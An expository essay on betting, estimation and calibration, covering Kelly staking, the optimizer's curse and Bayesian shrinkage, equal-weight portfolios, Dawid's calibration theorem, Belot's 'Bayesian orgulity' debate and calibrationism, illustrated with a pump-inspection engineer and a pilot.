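These losses depend on her utility function. Averaged over all possible sequences of wins and losses, staking 30% each time multiplies her wealth by 19 after a hundred bets, while staking 10% multiplies it by only 2.7. A few extremely lucky sequences account for the higher average. Someone who cared only about average wealth would stake everything each time, whether her credence was 0.55 or 0.65, and would almost certainly be ruined.

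For the logarithmic bettor, the cost of the error has a simple form. Since she stakes 2*c* − 1, she multiplies her wealth by 2*c* when she wins and by 2(1 − *c*) when she loses. If we subtract her growth from what she would have had with the correct credence, the difference is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{c} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-c}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *c* from *p*, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a chance of 0.55 and a credence of 0.65, it is 0.0212, the difference between +0.0050 and −0.0162. It is also how much higher her expected penalty under the logarithmic score is than it would be with the correct credence, and Schervish's theorem explains why.

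Suppose she has already staked a share *f* and is considering whether to stake slightly more. The extra stake is worthwhile only if her chance of winning is above (1 + *f*)/2, so the threshold is 0.55 for going beyond 10% and 0.65 for going beyond 30%. Choosing how much to stake is in effect a long series of small decisions with rising thresholds. If her credence is 0.65 and the true chance is 0.55, she gets every decision with a threshold between those values wrong. A decision with threshold *q* has weight 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is the weighting that produces the logarithmic score.

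If someone else had fixed the bet at, say, 1% of her wealth, the same error would have cost her nothing. She would have had to decide only whether to accept, and both 0.55 and 0.65 are above the threshold for accepting, which would have been very close to 0.5.

Because logarithmic utility has no lower bound, Foster and Hart's results for bounded utilities don't cover this bettor. If she is certain of winning, she stakes everything, and her first loss ruins her. Too little confidence is less dangerous, as long as she can only bet on winning or stay out. With a credence of 0.5 or less she doesn't bet, and the most she can lose is the growth of 0.0050 she would have had with the correct credence.

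For this reason, many gamblers and investors who use Kelly's rule stake only a fixed fraction of what it recommends, often half. Here is how the bettor with a credence of 0.65 would do at different chances of winning:

| Chance of winning | Full stake (30%) | Half (15%) | One third (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | +0.108 | +0.064 | +0.045 |
| 0.65 | +0.046 | +0.034 | +0.025 |
| 0.55 | −0.016 | +0.004 | +0.005 |
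| 0.50 | −0.047 | −0.011 | −0.005 |

Halving her stake reduces her growth by about a quarter if her credence is correct, but turns a steady loss into a gain if the chance is 0.55. Growth changes slowly near the best stake and falls increasingly fast beyond it, so staking somewhat too little reduces growth less than staking too much by the same amount.

Fractional staking has the same effect as changing her credence. At even money, half of her 30% stake is 15%, which is the full Kelly stake for a credence of 0.575, halfway between her 0.65 and the 0.5 at which the bet would be fair. Halving her stake is sensible if she tends to overrate her advantage, as people who pick the bets that look best to them often do. If she tends to underrate it, the smaller stake makes her error worse, as in the top row of the table. When the chance is 0.55, the best fraction is one third, but she would need to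 know the chance to work that out.

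## Why the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint

People who bet on whatever looks best to them tend to overestimate the bets they choose, even if their estimates are right on average over all the bets they consider. This happens because they are more likely to choose a bet they have overestimated than one they have underestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that the resulting disappointment can be substantial.

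Suppose the engineer has a hundred pumps. Each has a 0.2 chance of failing in any season, but she doesn't know this, so she estimates each pump's chance by the share of the last ten seasons in which it failed. Her estimates are unbiased, meaning that each would equal the true chance on average if the ten seasons were repeated many times. About eleven pumps will have had no failures, since 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107. She estimates their chance of failure at 0, skips the inspections and expects to lose nothing, but she loses an average of 20 on each. She also overestimates the danger from pumps that have failed four or five times, but those errors don't add to her losses, because inspecting those pumps is the right choice anyway.

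### Why unbiased estimates mislead

Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$, meaning its expected utility calculated with the chances, and let $V_i$ be an unbiased estimate of it. Let $k$ be the option with the highest estimate and $m$ the option with the highest true value. Then

$$V_k - \mu_k \;\ge\; V_m - \mu_k \;\ge\; V_m - \mu_m$$

The first inequality holds because $V_k$ is the highest estimate, and the second because $\mu_m$ is the highest true value. Since the estimates are unbiased, $V_m - \mu_m$ is zero on average. The agent's disappointment, $V_k - \mu_k$, is therefore at least zero on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that gives this proof, adds that the average is exactly zero only if she is certain to choose the best option.

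Every estimate can be right on average while the chosen one is too high. An estimate is unbiased if the many estimates the agent might have made of that option average out to its true value. But when she chooses by her estimates, the average true value of all the options to which she would give the same estimate is what matters. Her estimates match that average only if they are calibrated, and unbiased estimates need not be. For example, one in five of the pumps whose chance of failure the engineer puts at 0 fails.

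In their simplest example, Smith and Winkler consider options that are all worth exactly 0, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 1. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their results:

| Number of options | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the highest estimate | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.54 |

Someone who chooses the best-looking of the ten expects to gain about 1.54 and gains nothing. She has no regret, because no other option was better. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse lies in the optimistic estimate and not in the decision. The estimate can still cause a bad decision if she compares the winner with something outside the set. If taking any of the ten options costs 1, she will pay for a worthless option whenever the highest estimate is above 1,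 which happens 82% of the time.

The disappointment is smaller when the options differ more, because she is then more likely to choose the best one. Smith and Winkler's original figures made it shrink too fast, owing to an error in their simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction. These are some of the figures for three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ:

| Δ | Disappointment, as first published | Disappointment, corrected | Probability of choosing the best |
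|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

When Δ is 1, she finds the best option almost three times out of four, but she still overestimates her choice by about half a standard deviation.

Errors that the options share cause less disappointment on average than independent errors. For example, the estimated values of different ways to develop an oil field may all depend on one estimate of how much oil it holds. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the higher estimate is too high by 0.5 on average. If both estimates always have the same error, the average error is zero.

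### Pulling estimates toward the prior mean

Smith and Winkler recommend treating an estimate as evidence about an option's value and not as the value itself. The agent starts with prior probabilities for the true values, conditionalizes on the estimates, and ranks the options by her new expectations. Suppose her prior for a true value is normal with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the estimate $v$ has a normal error with variance $\sigma^2$. Her new expectation is

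$$\hat\mu = \mu_0 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(v-\mu_0)$$

The agent keeps a fraction of each estimate's distance from the prior mean. That fraction is close to 1 when the errors are small compared with the real differences between options, and close to 0 when they are large. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

Shrinkage can reverse a ranking. Suppose option A has an estimate of 10 with an error variance of 9, and option B has an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 1. If the prior mean is 0 and the prior variance is 1, then

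$$\hat\mu_A = \frac{1}{1+9}\times 10 = 1, \qquad \hat\mu_B = \frac{1}{1+1}\times 4 = 2$$

She should choose B. True values near 10 are so rare under this prior that most of A's high estimate is probably error. With a prior variance of 9, A's estimate would shrink only to 5 and B's to 3.6, so A would still rank higher. B ranks higher only if the prior variance is below 4.33. If all the options have the same prior and the same error variance, shrinkage never changes their order, though it can show that the best of them isn't worth its price.

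An agent with the right prior isn't disappointed on average. Her choice $k$ depends only on the estimates $V$. Once she knows them, her expectation for the true value of $k$ is $\hat\mu_k$, the number by which she chose it, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_k - \hat\mu_k] = \mathbb{E}_V\big[\mathbb{E}[\mu_k \mid V] - \hat\mu_k\big] = 0$$

An agent who chooses the option with the highest average true value given the estimates does at least as well on average as one who picks the highest raw estimate, because whatever the estimates are, no other option has a higher average true value given them.

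Dawid pointed out in 1994 that a Bayesian does not discount an estimate further for being the highest of ten, since she has already conditioned on all the data. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, illustrated this with a simulation in which the prior variance was 1 and the error variance 4, so that each estimate should shrink to 0.2 of its size. He took 500 options at random and another 500 that each had the highest estimate in a group of ten. The slope of the line relating true values to estimates was 0.19 for the random options and 0.20 for those with the highest estimates.

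The agent needs an adjustment beyond shrinkage if someone has filtered the data before she sees them. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two uses of experiments at a technology company. Shrinkage is enough if the company tests many different changes to a product and launches the successful ones. But if it tests one change many times and estimates the effect only from the successful tests, it also has to account for the tests it left out.

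### When the prior is wrong

The proof that she won't be disappointed assumes that the true values have the distribution she gives them. Suppose she chooses among ten options whose true values vary around 0 with variance 1, and her estimates have an error variance of 1. The table shows what happens on average if she assumes a different variance for the true values:

| Prior variance she assumes | Share of the estimate she keeps | Value she expects | Value she gets |
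|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 1.09 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.96 | 1.09 |
| No shrinkage | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 |

She picks the same option every time, because the errors are equally large for all ten. If they weren't, the wrong prior could also make her pick the wrong option, as with A and B. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that people who know little tend to use priors that are too wide, so they remove only part of the curse. A prior with the wrong mean also leads to disappointment. If she thinks options like these are worth 1 on average when the true average is 0, and moves each estimate halfway toward her average, she will expect 0.5 too much.

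Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the prior should come from. One source is the record of similar options. At Meta, Mudd and his colleagues used past experiments to estimate how much the effects of product changes vary. They tested shrinkage on 167 experiments that had replications. The average error was 1.280 thousandths with the raw estimates and 1.121 when they shrank every estimate by the usual formula. It fell to 1.012 with their own method, which also adjusts the prior variance for each experiment according to the size of its estimate.

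In a longer paper with the same title, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) prove that this method leaves extremely large estimates almost unchanged. With the same starting variance of 1, their formula gives option A a value of 7.4 and option B a value of 3.2, so A still ranks above B. How the prior treats extreme values therefore determines whether an estimate of 10 is probably an error or a rare discovery, and an agent will have seen few such values.

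Senn found that the result can depend heavily on a part of the prior that seems unimportant. In one of his examples, a laboratory tests a hundred related drugs. One scores 3 and the others average 1. The error variance is 0.5, and the prior for any single drug has mean 0 and variance 1. If the drugs' true values are independent, the expected value of the best-looking drug is 2, whatever the others scored. If the whole family of drugs shares a quarter of the prior variance, Senn's formula gives 2.19. If they share all of it, so that the drugs are equally good, the formula gives 1.01. Someone who tested only the best-looking drug would get 2 in every case, and so would have no reason to consider how much of the variance is shared.

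An agent without a prior she trusts can use one set of data to choose an option and another to estimate its value. If the engineer chooses a pump supplier using last year's tests and predicts its performance from independent tests this year, her prediction is unbiased because the errors in the new tests did not affect her choice. However, she has less evidence to choose with. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares such corrections for experiments, finds that the best one depends on the decision-maker's aim, since removing bias usually makes an estimate more variable. Some learning algorithms use a similar separation. Optimizing an AI system against an imperfect model of reward leads to a related overestimate.

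Using separate data to choose an option and to evaluate it doesn't help if both sets lead to the same mistake. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) reports a simulation of assigning refugees to cities in which no assignment could produce more employment than a random one. A standard method, which fits a model to past data, uses it to choose assignments, and uses a model again to predict the results, gave estimated gains of around 60% when the true gain was zero. Even if the second model is fitted to fresh data, both models may overestimate how well certain refugees do in a certain city. Those refugees are then assigned there, and the predicted benefit is still too high.

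Published studies of refugee assignment had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that those gains weren't real, and one of the research teams responded to the criticism with new estimates that don't rely on such a model. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, and 53 of them relied on such a model.

### Estimated portfolios and equal shares

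Investors face the same problem when they divide their money among assets. In Harry Markowitz's standard theory, an investor chooses the shares that give her the best balance of expected return and variance. With 25 assets, she must estimate 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances. With 50 assets, she must estimate 1,325 numbers in all. She doesn't need any of these estimates if she divides her money equally among the assets.

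*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compares equal division with 14 optimizing models on seven data sets. One model took averages from past returns at face value, and others corrected for estimation error. The paper evaluates each portfolio on returns not used to choose it, with three measures: return relative to risk, the riskless return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, and the amount of trading required. None of the models was consistently better than equal division on any of these measures.

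Using figures typical of the US stock market, they also calculated that the uncorrected model would need about 3,000 months of data (250 years) for 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50, before it could be expected to beat equal division. Investors commonly use ten years. The corrected models needed somewhat less data, but still far more than anyone has.

The main difficulty is estimating expected returns. If a stock's yearly return has a standard deviation of 20%, the average estimated from ten years of data has a standard error of 20/√10 = 6.3 percentage points. If 25 stocks had the same expected return and the errors were independent, the stock with the highest estimate would seem about 12 points better than it is, and the optimizer would put a large share of the money into it. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites earlier work finding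 that errors in expected returns do roughly ten times as much harm as comparable errors in variances.

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) replied that the estimates were at fault, not optimization. Averages over a short recent period often imply returns that no sensible investor would expect. Optimized portfolios usually did better than equal division when they were based on longer histories or simple but plausible assumptions. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) similarly found that investors with a modest ability to forecast returns gained substantially from optimizing, even after trading costs, and gained more when they had more assets to choose from. But *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the 2009 comparison and found that changing the length of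 the data window or the time between trades did not allow optimized portfolios to beat equal division systematically.

These results are compatible. The 2009 study and its replication show that past returns alone give too little information to support an optimized portfolio. Kritzman and Allen and their co-authors gave the optimizer better information. Replacing a recent average with a long-run or merely plausible figure has much the same effect as shrinking it toward a prior, so their results support optimizing only for investors who have such a figure. The 2009 results also don't show that equal division is best. According to *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?* (2020), the differences in performance that DeMiguel and his co-authors found are statistically insignificant. Equal shares can also do better than an estimated optimum even when they are far from the true one.

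### Bias, variance and simple rules

The average squared error of an estimate has two parts:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A method's bias is the difference between the true value and the average of the estimates it would give on repeated samples. Its variance measures how much those estimates differ from sample to sample. The engineer's estimates from ten-season records have no bias but high variance. If she knows the average failure rate for each make and uses that as her estimate for every pump of that make, her estimates have no variance, but they are biased for any pump that differs from the average.

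Suppose the pumps' chances of failure vary around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If she estimates 0.2 for every pump, her average squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025. If she uses each pump's own record over *n* seasons, her average squared error is 0.1575/*n*, which is higher until she has 63 seasons of data. In the store where half the pumps have a 0.02 chance of failing and the other half 0.38, the pumps differ much more, so their own records are more accurate than a uniform estimate of 0.2 after four seasons.

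Shrinkage combines a pump's record with the average for all pumps. With ten seasons of data and a standard deviation of 0.05, the engineer should keep 0.137 of the difference between the two. A pump with a clean record then gets an estimate of 0.173, which is above her threshold, so she inspects it. Her average squared error is 0.0022, only slightly better than the 0.0025 she gets by ignoring the records. If she misjudges how much the pumps differ and keeps more than 0.27 of the difference, twice the right amount, she does worse than by ignoring them. The simple rule of ignoring the records gives up a small possible gain but avoids this risk.

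Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use bias and variance to explain how people can make more accurate judgments by ignoring information. A flexible method can fit real patterns more closely, but it also fits random noise in the data. This argument for simple rules would apply even if thinking took no effort and information were free. The usual defence is that simple rules save effort but are somewhat less accurate, as when a traveller takes the first satisfactory hotel room.

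It doesn't apply everywhere, and Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves ask in which environments a given rule succeeds or fails. The engineer could inspect every pump, or she could skip those with clean records over ten seasons and inspect the rest. Her average loss per pump depends on the store:

| Store | Inspect every pump | Skip pumps with clean records |
|---|---|---|
| Every pump has a 0.2 chance of failing | 10 | 11.1 |
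| Half have a 0.02 chance, half 0.38 | 10 | 6.8 |

In the uniform store, clean records are due to luck, and she loses by relying on them. In the mixed store, nearly all the pumps with clean records are good ones. Estimating their chance of failure at 0 is still too optimistic, since about 2.4% of them fail, but she is right to skip them. She can find out which store she is in by counting the clean records, because about 11 of every hundred pumps will have one in the uniform store and about 41 in the mixed store.

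## Whether agents can allow for their own miscalibration

The engineer can find out which store she is in by counting clean records. Similarly, she could use a record of her own forecasts to find out how far to trust her credences. But if her credences are coherent and she learns each result before making the next forecast, she must already be certain that those credences will match the frequencies in the long run.

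### Dawid's theorem

Dawid proved this in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Let $c_i$ be the engineer's credence that pump $i$ will fail, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. Someone picks a set of pumps on which to test her, such as all those to which she gives about 0.05. If $S_k$ is the set of test pumps among the first $k$ and $n_k$ is their number, then by her own credences it has probability 1 that

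$$\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in S_k}(y_i - c_i) \to 0$$

as long as $n_k$ grows without limit. All her credences have to come from one probability function, which she updates by conditionalization, and she has to know the earlier results when she makes each forecast. The tester has to decide whether to include a pump before anyone knows its result, since otherwise he could pick only the pumps that failed.

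The proof treats her errors like winnings in a fair game. Given everything she knows, she expects $y_i - c_i$ to be zero, because $c_i$ is her own expectation of $y_i$. Over a long series, such errors average out.

Suppose she gives each pump a 0.05 probability of failing whatever happened to the earlier ones. She must then treat the failures as independent and give a probability of about one in ten million to 20 or more failures among the next hundred pumps. If 20 do fail, her forecast for the next pump is still 0.05. Dawid concludes that a coherent forecaster of this kind must completely discount the possibility that she is miscalibrated, however strong the evidence against her.

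The theorem concerns what an agent expects, and she can be wrong. An engineer who considers only failure chances of 0.02 and 0.08 is certain that her credence and the failure rate will both settle at the same one of those numbers. If one pump in five fails instead, the theorem still holds, because her credences gave that record probability zero.

Some calibration tests are also much easier to pass than others. An engineer who assumes that all pumps fail independently with the same unknown chance will move her credence toward the overall failure rate, so she will look calibrated over the whole record even if failures come in clusters. A tester can expose her mistake by checking only the pumps that immediately follow a failure.

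### Is the certainty a defect?

Dawid was troubled by his result that a coherent forecaster must give zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run. He accepts a version of what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, under which an agent should give a probability above zero to anything that might happen, apart from negligible possibilities such as a dart hitting one exact point. Miscalibration is not negligible in this way, because forecasters are often miscalibrated and no realistic forecaster would be sure of her own record.

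The conflict would disappear if some coherent set of credences were guaranteed to be calibrated. Dawid doubted that one existed, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none does. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, gives a simple argument. Suppose each pump fails if the engineer's credence that it will fail is below 0.5, and keeps running otherwise. Her credences will then be miscalibrated, and a sequence like this exists for any fixed rule that sets credences from past results.

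Belot develops the complaint in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), whose title uses an old word for pride. He imagines an agent who sees the digits of an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one at a time, and wants to know whether the sequence is periodic. No finite stretch can settle this. If she keeps an open mind, so that further digits could always push her credence above or below one half, some sequences will make her keep changing her mind forever. She must give the set of all such sequences probability zero. Belot accepts that every method can fail at this task, but he objects that a Bayesian agent must be certain that she won't fail.

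Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, replied that coherence is a very mild constraint. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, even though they will soon be wrong. He also pointed out that nobody has the credences Dawid describes, since the forecaster would have to anticipate every future discovery and decide beforehand how to respond to it. If she had done that, her credences would already include her response to a bad record. Also, no finite record determines what happens in the limit.

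Later defenders questioned the sense in which miscalibration is "typical". Belot uses a game in which two players take turns adding finite stretches of results to an endless record. A property is typical if the second player can guarantee that the record has it, whatever the first does. She can make a forecaster miscalibrated by adding enough results that go against the forecasts. But she can also add 99 failures for every earlier result on one turn, and 99 survivals for every earlier result on the next, so a typical record has a failure rate that swings forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, call such topological standards self-defeating because they require extreme credences about how frequencies behave in the long run.

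This is a good reason not to expect typical records, but Belot may not need anyone to expect them. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, argue that Cisewski and her co-authors attribute overly strong conditions to him. On the more compelling version of his argument, the theory is at fault because it doesn't permit modesty. Nielsen and Stewart answer this version by extending Adam Elga's proposal to give up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Without that rule, an agent can coherently doubt that she will reach the truth. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, thinks that Belot's argument succeeds against agents with precise credences but doesn't apply as straightforwardly to agents with imprecise ones. Zaffora Blando (2024), in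 *Pride and Probability*, shows that success is typical for several classes of problems, though not for every sufficiently complex problem.

The engineer will never see an infinite record. Simon Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that Belot's worry largely goes away if we consider learning from a large but finite number of observations. A coherent agent can give some probability to being miscalibrated over the next hundred pumps, but the credences in question also determine that probability. For the engineer who always says 0.05, it is one in ten million, whether or not she accepts countable additivity. To take the possibility of miscalibration seriously, she needs a check that doesn't rely on those credences.

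### Correcting a forecaster from her record

Her manager can provide one. He doesn't have to accept her reports as probabilities, because he can treat them as readings from a gauge. If $F$ is the event that the pump fails, his credence after hearing her report $c$ should be

$$P(F \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(c \mid F)\,P(F) + P(c \mid \lnot F)\,P(\lnot F)}$$

Suppose a forecaster reports the probability that a pump will fail, and a decision-maker uses her report to decide whether to order an inspection. If he has a long record of her reports on similar pumps, his probability of failure given her report will be close to how often pumps failed after she gave that report. If pumps fail one time in five when she reports 0.05, he replaces 0.05 with 0.2 and orders the inspection. The same correction applies to any forecaster with a record, including a language model.

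With a short record, he should move only part of the way. Suppose he gives her report as much weight as he would give to $m$ observed pumps. If $k$ out of $n$ pumps with that report have failed, a standard formula for his corrected credence is

$$c^* = \frac{mc + k}{m + n}$$

With $m = 20$ and one pump in five failing, his credence reaches the threshold of 0.1 after ten pumps, 0.125 after twenty and 0.175 after a hundred.

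Whether the engineer can correct herself in this way is less clear. She would seem to give the same pump two probabilities, 0.05 and 0.2. This is harmless if she made all her forecasts in January and saw the results in December, because 0.05 was her credence before she learned her record and 0.2 is her credence afterwards. But if she saw each result as it came in, her latest forecast of 0.05 should already have taken her record into account. Dawid concludes that recalibrating such forecasts is incoherent.

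Dawid still recommends that forecasters recalibrate, even though the process is incoherent. A hospital will revise or discard a statistical system for diagnosis once its predictions clearly conflict with what happens to patients, and Dawid thinks a forecaster must treat her own probabilities just as tentatively. He admits that this is not guaranteed to improve her forecasts. The paper *The calibration question* allows a forecaster to attribute a bad run to luck, but adds that she must weigh this explanation against how inadequate she thinks her knowledge is. If she gave each pump a 0.05 probability of failing, luck is a reasonable explanation for two failures among ten pumps, but a very poor one for twenty among a hundred. Many practising Bayesians see no conflict between their approach and checking calibration. The blog post *Yes, checking calibration of probability forecasts is part of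 Bayesian statistics* (2012) points out that the first chapter of the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* already compares forecasts with results.

The engineer can also avoid the incoherence by copying her manager. She can treat the 0.05 that comes to mind when she looks at a pump as evidence, like an instrument reading, and combine it with the record to form her actual credence, 0.2. But Dawid's theorem then applies to her corrected credences, so she must be certain that they will be calibrated.

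### When the corrected numbers don't add up

Correcting each credence based only on its stated value can make an agent's credences incoherent. Suppose events to which the engineer gives 1/3 have happened a quarter of the time. She now has a pump with exactly one fault, in either the bearing, the seal or the motor, and she gives each possibility 1/3. Correcting each credence to 0.25 makes them add up to 0.75 instead of 1, so she would accept bets that together guarantee her a loss.

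Her correction also makes her forecast less accurate wherever the fault is, raising the sum of her squared errors from 0.6667 to 0.6875. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove the link between coherence and accuracy for any proper scoring rule. Nor can the corrected numbers all match the frequencies of the three faults, because those frequencies add up to 1 in any series of such pumps. Van Fraassen (1983) showed that obeying the laws of probability is equivalent to meeting a basic requirement of this kind on frequencies. If she scales the three numbers up until they add to 1, she returns to her original 1/3 for each.

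An agent's record can combine forecasts that need correcting with forecasts that don't. Suppose she made 120 forecasts of 1/3, and 30 came true. Sixty of them were made in sets of three, each set covering three possibilities of which exactly one had to occur, so 20 of those came true. The other 60 were about separate events, and only 10 of them came true. She should leave the forecasts made in sets at 1/3 and correct the separate ones to 1/6.

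In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), Teddy Seidenfeld argued that surveys of people's calibration are useless for correcting their credences unless the surveyor considers how the questions are connected. He also argued that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another if they get feedback, since each is sure that she will be calibrated in the long run.

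He objects that calibration in the short run rewards forecasters for hiding what they know. Suppose the engineer can recognize fifty good pumps with a 0.02 chance of failing and fifty bad ones with a 0.38 chance. Her employer penalizes her by the squared difference between each number she states and the frequency of failure among the pumps she gave it to, averaged over all the pumps. If she states the true chances, her expected penalty is 0.00255. If she says 0.2 for every pump, it halves to 0.00128, because the frequency in a group of a hundred is easier to predict. But someone who acts on 0.2 loses 4 more per pump than someone who acts on the true chances. The Brier score doesn't reward this deception, because it also penalizes her for lumping unlike pumps together.

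### The pilot and the thermometer

An agent's record may show how often she is right even if it includes few cases in which she stated the same credence. If a thermometer is right four times out of five, someone who knows nothing else about the temperature should have a credence of about 0.8 in its reading. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), Roger White asks whether people should treat their own opinions this way. If so, it seems that nobody can trust her own conviction over someone else's unless she already had reason to think herself more reliable.

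Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, discusses a case due to Elga. A pilot flying to Hawaii realizes that she may not have enough fuel to get there, in which case she has to land at once. Her evidence entails either that she has enough or that she doesn't. She does the calculation and concludes that she has enough. Ground control then tells her that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning, and that pilots at this height reach the conclusion their evidence entails only half the time. Many philosophers think that her credence that she has enough fuel should now be 0.5, even if her calculation was correct.

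Calibrationism explains this judgment. On this view, a person's credence in a conclusion should equal her expected reliability, which is the probability she should give to her judgment being correct, worked out without relying on the reasoning in question. Otherwise, a cocky pilot could accept that most pilots in her position are right only half the time, but use her own calculation that she has enough fuel to conclude that she must be right this time.

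The comparison with a thermometer also shows when the two numbers should be equal. Let $b$ be the pilot's credence that she has enough fuel, setting aside her calculation and the readings it used, and let $r$ be the chance that she judges correctly, whichever answer is true. Once she has judged that she has enough, her credence should be

$$\frac{rb}{rb + (1-r)(1-b)}$$

This equals $r$ when $b$ is 0.5. But if nine flights in ten on this route have enough fuel, a pilot who is right half the time should have a credence of 0.9, because a judgment no better than a coin toss gives her no reason to depart from that rate. With $r = 0.6$, her credence should be 0.93. A calibrationist can accept this, since the figure for the route doesn't depend on the pilot's suspect reasoning and can count toward her expected reliability, but the pilot can't take her credence directly from ground control's message.

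### Schoenfield's dilemma

Schoenfield asks which proposition should get this credence. Suppose pilots at a lower altitude judge correctly 60% of the time, and one of them judges that she has enough fuel when her evidence supports the opposite. On one version of calibrationism, she should have a credence of 0.6 that she has enough, because that is what she judged, while on the other she should have a credence of 0.6 that she doesn't, because that is what her evidence supports.

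The first version makes rationality too easy to achieve. Suppose an engineer with an excellent record reads a maintenance log carelessly and judges that a badly worn pump is sound. Setting this reasoning aside, she has good reason to think that she is right 95% of the time. On the first version, her credence of 0.95 that the pump is sound is then rational, whatever evidence the log contains. Schoenfield argues that, on this version, a confident belief can almost never be irrational if the believer expects to be reliable. She concedes that there are ways to resist the argument, but thinks they work in too few cases. Her opponents also can't dismiss cases like the engineer's as unusual, because people nearly always have some evidence about how reliable they are.

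The second version doesn't excuse the careless engineer, but Schoenfield finds it puzzling and unmotivated. The pilot has to assign credence 0.6 to a conclusion she didn't reach, based on how often the conclusions pilots do reach are correct. That figure doesn't measure how often the evidence supports the correct conclusion. In the original case, the evidence entails the answer, so the conclusion it supports is always true.

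Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa have defended the second version, and David Christensen favours something close to it. He thinks it would be very damaging if a person's original evidence had no bearing on what she should believe after hearing that she may be wrong. Thomas Kelly avoids the dilemma by requiring less. On his view, both the evidence and the warning count, so the pilot may have to lower her confidence, but not all the way to 0.5. This is also plausible for the careless engineer, but it doesn't specify which number either of them should use.

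Schoenfield's distinction between the best plan to follow and the best plan to make suggests another reply, that the pilot's lower credence is part of the best plan to make. Horowitz prefers to defend rational learning as a disposition, and has more recently raised a further problem for defending it as a plan. If people judge a plan to respond rationally by how it turns out when they carry it out, they will consider only situations in which they do respond rationally. Evidence that they might not, such as a warning about hypoxia, could then never count, and the cocky pilot would be right to disregard it.

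### A good procedure and a supported credence

The claim that recalibrating is a good procedure is easily confused with the claim that the recalibrated credence is the one the evidence supports, but it is much easier to defend. Suppose a hundred pilots calculate that they have enough fuel, all are warned that they may have miscalculated, and half of them are wrong. If a needless landing loses 1 and running out of fuel loses 1,000, the group loses 50,000 if everyone flies on and 50 if everyone lands. A rule of landing after such a warning is plainly better, and we can see this without examining any one pilot's gauges.

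The rule's success doesn't show that a particular pilot's evidence supports 0.5. If her calculation was correct, her evidence entails that she has enough fuel, and every coherent probability function assigns probability 1 to whatever the evidence entails, with or without a message about hypoxia. Anyone who thinks her evidence supports 0.5 therefore needs a notion of support that allows for her limited ability to work out what it entails, but one can reject that notion and still advise her to land.

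Similarly, the engineer's correction from 0.05 to 0.2 halves her average loss in the mixed store. But if she has a log showing that this pump is one of the good ones, her evidence supports a credence of 0.02, and the correction leads her to pay for an inspection she doesn't need.

A forecaster who knows nothing about pumps can still guarantee that she will be calibrated. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) derives the known methods for doing this from a single idea. Suppose she may state only multiples of 0.05. She wants a number that matches the failure rate among the earlier pumps she gave it to. *Calibeating* (2022) notes that there may be no such number. In that case there will be two neighbouring numbers, the lower of which has been too low so far and the higher too high, and she can choose between them at random. A failure makes her record worse at the lower number and better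 at the higher one, and a survival does the reverse. With the right odds, neither result can make her record much worse on average, as long as nobody who controls the pumps sees her choice first.

In the long run, she will be calibrated to within a small margin whatever the pumps do, even if someone is trying to make her look bad. Foster and Hart's result linking calibration to decisions implies that people who act on her numbers will do nearly as well as they could with any other rule based on those numbers alone. But she may say 0.2 about a pump instead of 0.15 only because of how a coin landed.

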